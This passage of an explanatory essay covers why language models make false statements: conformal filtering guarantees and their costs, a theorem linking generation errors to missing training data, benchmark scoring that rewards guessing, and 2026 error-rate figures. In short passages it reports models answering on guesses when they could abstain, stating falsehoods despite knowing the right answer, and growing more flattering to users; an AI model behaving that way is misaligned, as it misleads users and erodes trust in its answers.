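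For each calibration question i, let sᵢ be the highest confidence score given to any false claim in the model's answer, or zero if there is no false claim. This is the cut-off that would have been just high enough to remove all the false claims. Let α be the error rate that the builder is willing to accept. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) sets out the calculation, which amounts to this:

> q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the scores s₁, …, sₙ

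The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The system keeps only claims with a confidence score above q, so the probability that all of them are true is at least 1 − α.

Suppose the builder has 99 calibration questions and accepts an error rate of 10%. Since 100 × 0.9 is 90, q is the 90th smallest score, say 0.82. A user asks about Alan Turing, and the model answers with three claims. It gives 0.97 to "Turing was born in London", 0.91 to "he published his halting theorem in 1936" and 0.64 to "he studied at Oxford". The system deletes the third claim, which is false, and shows the user the other two.

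The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. The new question also has a score, which is unknown. If the question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked. The chance that its score is no higher than q is therefore at least 90%, and when this happens, the cut-off removes every false claim. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) also gives an upper bound for the general method, 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 91% in this example. That bound requires that no scores be tied.

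The argument makes no assumption about how the language model works or how good its confidence scores are. If the scores are poor, the cut-off rises and the system deletes more true claims along with the false ones. The guarantee is compatible with every undecidability theorem because it allows some errors and lets the system delete every claim.

### What the guarantee costs

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) measured how often filtering leaves an answer empty in systems that look up documents before answering. With a target of 95%, GPT-6 Luna's answers kept at least one claim on only 17% of the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Llama 3.1 8B did best on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where its answers kept at least one claim on 60%. Across all combinations of models and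 question sets, the filter kept between 11% and 43% of the claims.

The 95% is a share of all outputs, including the empty ones. When 83% of outputs are empty, the system meets the target if at least about 71% of the remaining answers contain only supported claims. When 40% are empty, the minimum is about 92%. The actual rates may be higher, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover the reliability of non-empty answers, which is what a reader wants to know.

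The guarantee is also an average over topics. Suppose nine in ten questions are about history, where the filter succeeds 98% of the time, and the rest are about medicine, where it succeeds 18% of the time. The overall success rate is 90%, but the medical answers are unreliable. In 2024 Cherian and colleagues extended the method to give guarantees for separate groups of questions. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a guarantee of this type for a method that combines several models. The paper also warns that a filter can be valid and still keep too few claims to be useful.

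The 90% success rate is also an average over possible sets of calibration questions. With 99 questions, the true success rate of a particular filter is typically about three percentage points above or below 90%. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

A builder can get a system to answer many more questions by giving up the guarantee. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, asked 11 models to list the information they needed for each question, rate their confidence in it, and answer only if the average rating was at least 0.9. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the models answered 88% of the time, and about 90% of those answers were right. Wrong answers fell to 8.9% of all questions, from 13.1% when the models had to answer everything. Şenol classifies about two thirds of the abstentions as lost value rather than avoided errors.

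These results aren't directly comparable with the conformal ones because the questions and targets differ. Şenol's figures are measurements on one test, and according to the paper, the 0.9 threshold is not a calibrated probability. The builder of a conformal filter can choose the error rate in advance and has a proof that the filter will meet it on average if the assumptions hold.

### When the questions change

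The main assumption is that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. When it holds, the method works as the theory predicts. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) used conformal filtering to keep the relevant passages among those a system retrieves before it answers. The filters met or slightly exceeded their targets at every error rate tested, from 5% to 40%.

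If the source changes, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose 10% of the calibration questions led to a false claim with a confidence score above the cut-off q, but users of a new product ask harder questions, and 40% of those lead to such a claim. The success rate falls from 90% to 60%, while the cut-off stays the same and nothing in the output reveals the change. The builder would have to collect new questions, check the answers and calibrate again. Someone who looks for questions on which the model is confidently wrong can push the success rate even lower.

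The right answer to the same question can change over time. Suppose a builder calibrates a system shortly before a country replaces its president. The claim that the old president is in office is true during calibration and false a few months later, but the model may give it the same confidence both times.

The guarantee also depends on the judge that decides which claims are true during calibration. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) treats this judge as an oracle, but suggests it could be another trained model that compares each claim with a reference text. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), the small language model gpt-5-nano labels the claims. If the judge makes mistakes, the filter guarantees only that the judge would probably accept the remaining claims.

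Undecidability can still limit conformal guarantees, because it restricts which claims can be labelled for calibration. Suppose a builder wants a guarantee for claims about whether programs halt. Labelling a claim that a program runs forever requires a proof that it does. The calibration set therefore can't include programs like Antihydra, which nobody had settled by September 2025. The guarantee then covers new programs that are as easy to settle as those in the set, but it probably leaves out the programs that people most need help with.

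## What causes false statements in practice?

Researchers at OpenAI asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. No theorem about computability explains these errors, because for any single question, some trivial program prints the right answer. The model lacked the information or failed to use it, and it guessed when it could have abstained.

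### Are any benchmark questions undecidable?

Most evidence about false statements comes from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with an answer key. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 short factual questions. Every benchmark is decidable in Turing's sense because it has a finite number of questions.

A benchmark question could still be undecidable in a particular theory, as Goodstein's theorem is in Peano arithmetic. But whoever writes the answer key must know the answer, so someone has already settled the question by other means.

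Sultan and colleagues' questions about whether C programs halt come closest to the undecidability theorems, but the graders know all the answers. GPT-5's errors clustered in programs with several threads, a feature that has no special role in Turing's theorem.

Benchmark answer keys exclude the questions for which undecidability might matter most. In September 2025, nobody could have graded an answer about whether the Antihydra machine halts, so benchmarks can't measure how often models make false claims about problems like that. A model could still avoid making false claims about them by abstaining.

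### Facts that the training data doesn't contain

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, will make errors even if its training data contains none. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Half the statements in their validity test come from the same source as the training data and are all valid. The other half are random picks from a set of E plausible errors. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. We count its verdict as "valid" if that probability is above 1/E. The theorem is then roughly:

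> error rate when generating text ≥ 2 × error rate on the validity test

The exact version subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. One is V/E, where V is the number of valid statements, and the other measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a model can make on the test. If the model accepts an error, it must generate that error with a probability above 1/E. The test presents the same error with a probability of only 1/(2E), so the error counts at least twice as much in generation as on the test.

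Now suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text, which lowers its test score by 5 percentage points. Calibration here means only that the statements below the threshold have the same total probability under the model as in the training text, which is 10%. Each valid statement below the threshold can have a probability of at most 1/E, so if errors far outnumber valid statements, nearly all of the 10% goes to errors.

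Ordinary training tends to produce this kind of calibration. If a model gave the whole group too much or too little probability, scaling that probability down or up would improve its predictions, and training usually finds such simple improvements.

If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years), so it can do no better than chance on the validity test. The theorem then implies that almost every date it generates for that person will be wrong.

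To estimate how often such people come up, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing but is unrelated to the halting problem. A training example picked at random is absent from the rest of the data exactly when it appeared only once. The share of examples that appear only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new.

If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, then about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will be about people who aren't in the data. A calibrated base model will get at least about 20% of the new questions wrong. The model could have memorised a birthday that appeared once, so the errors come from questions about the missing people.

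The exact bound includes corrections that shrink as the data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, they lower the bound from 20% to about 19% with a billion training examples, and to about 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that memorises what it has seen and has an error rate barely above 20%, so the bound can't be much higher.

Kalai and colleagues explain that training can't depend on the answers to questions missing from the data, so their proof can treat those answers as if they were chosen after training. In their diagonal argument, Xu and colleagues also choose the right answer after the model has answered, but they choose it to make the model wrong. Kalai and colleagues choose it at random, which is a fair way to describe birthdays. Their result therefore applies to the actual world, and unlimited computing power wouldn't help the model, because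 the training data doesn't contain the information it needs.

The bound doesn't apply to a model that gives up calibration. OpenAI's system with a database and a calculator, for example, does so by abstaining. The bound also doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but they became notorious for inventing references to publications, even though other texts usually mention a real publication repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from the network itself, because it stores titles less reliably than a database would.

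Letter counting is a clearer case of a poor model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Models receive text as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out before answering and correctly counted one.

Training data also contains mistakes, which a model may repeat. The theorem assumes perfect data, so real base models may do worse than its bound.

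### Why guessing pays

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this by rewarding guesses. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its instructions an abstention could still rank below an answer with factual errors.

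A penalty for wrong answers changes this. To make abstaining the better choice whenever a model's confidence is below t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. At 80% confidence, answering gains 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6.

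Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for a simple method of reducing errors. In February 2026, they gave four models the SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

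| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's share of right answers. A developer who wanted to top a leaderboard that ranks models by that share would leave the check out.

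Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. The check now improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers and did not abstain. But stating the rule didn't make the models careful enough without the check. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

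A smaller comparison in the same paper gives the most direct evidence that guessing causes errors. GPT-5-mini answered 16% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 21% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When instructed that only right answers counted and that it should guess if unsure, it answered 22% correctly and 77% wrongly. The model and the questions were the same, so neither missing knowledge nor undecidability can explain the extra errors.

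The experiments don't show that developers rejected methods like the consistency check because of leaderboards. That part of the argument is plausible, since companies advertise their leaderboard scores, but confirming it would require evidence from inside the companies.

### Learning from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that detecting false statements automatically is usually impossible if the detector is trained only on true statements.

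The detector has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. It can check whether a chatbot would output any particular statement. It receives the true statements of the actual world one at a time, and after each one it gives a verdict on whether the chatbot ever states a falsehood. It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector can succeed if and only if a learner could identify the actual world from the same examples. This is the problem of identifying a language from examples, which E. Mark Gold studied in 1967, and it can be solved for few lists of worlds.

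For example, suppose a rule allows either all positive whole numbers or only those up to some limit, and a chatbot claims that every number is allowed. An opponent shows the detector the allowed number 1 over and over until the detector flags the claim as false. It must eventually do so, because the limit might be 1. The opponent then repeats 2 until the detector flags the claim again, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so there is no limit and the claim is true, but the detector flags it infinitely often.

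This argument doesn't assume the detector is a program. A detector with access to correct answers about halting would fail too, so the obstacle is a lack of information rather than undecidability.

Labelled errors remove the obstacle for every list of worlds, because the detector then sees all statements marked true or false. It accepts the chatbot until it meets a statement marked false that the chatbot would output. If the chatbot states any falsehoods, the detector eventually meets one. Karbasi and colleagues think this partly explains why human feedback has been so useful in training.

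True text can already contain such labels, as in "7 is not allowed". If the text eventually included every true statement of this kind, the detector wouldn't need an expert to mark the errors. Real text explicitly denies only a tiny share of the falsehoods a chatbot might state, so feedback is still valuable. The theorem also concerns a verdict on everything a chatbot could ever say, so it doesn't rule out a detector that judges one statement at a time and is usually right.

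### Questions that take too long

Some questions have answers that a program could calculate, but not in any reasonable time. OpenAI gives the example "What is the decryption of h?", where h is a message encrypted with a secret key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program can tell correct decryptions from incorrect ones much better than chance. Suppose a language model classifies 51% of them correctly, an error rate of 49%. If it is calibrated and there are many possible messages, its error rate when generating decryptions will be at least about twice that, or 98%.

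The question is decidable because there are only finitely many keys. Given enough messages and their encrypted versions, a program could try each key until one fits. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

Users rarely ask chatbots to break modern encryption, and "I don't know" is an acceptable answer when they do. This kind of computational hardness therefore probably causes only a small share of the false statements people see.

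### Answering despite signs of doubt

A model can also state a falsehood when it has the right answer, as Ren and colleagues' honesty test showed. Better knowledge alone wouldn't prevent this, since the models trained with more compute tended to know more but also to lie more often.

In other cases, a model answers a question even though its internal activity indicates that the question has no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten fairly small models on three sets of questions. The unanswerable questions included open questions with no definite answer, and questions about documents from which the dataset's creators had removed a passage needed for the answer.

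Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that would begin an abstention. The sign of this difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Yet if we pick one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, the difference is smaller for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The models therefore had some information about which questions they couldn't answer, but often failed to act on it.

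Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to typically about 5% of each network's components. Components in earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and later ones counteracted this, often too weakly. A small classifier using the activity of these components chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

This shows that some false answers are avoidable with information the model already has. It isn't evidence of lying, since an internal signal need not be a belief.

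### Error rates in late 2026

Published error rates differ widely because they measure different things. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests models on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of its test, launched in October 2026. It reports the percentage of right answers, a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), and a "hallucination rate" (the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully right). Some figures in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the published ones.

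| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers of any model, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54 to Fable's 46. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good; otherwise Carbon is. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, so neither figure shows how often the models err in everyday use.

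A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. It is a tiny model that presumably abstained on almost everything it didn't know.

Developers' own figures need similar care. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI revised its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra on the day it was published, lowering the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and the previous model's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance.

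Models also answer easy questions inconsistently. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, asks simple questions many times and gives credit only if the model is right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, managed this on just over 92% of the groups of questions. When one success was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%. Nearly all the failures were therefore on questions that the model sometimes answered correctly.

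Error rates have also changed too quickly for a mathematical limit to explain them. In November 2025, the best models' net scores were only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the earlier version of the test. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study which found that almost half of the known weaknesses it examined in language models disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever invent references, but over the same period models became more likely to tell users what they want to hear.
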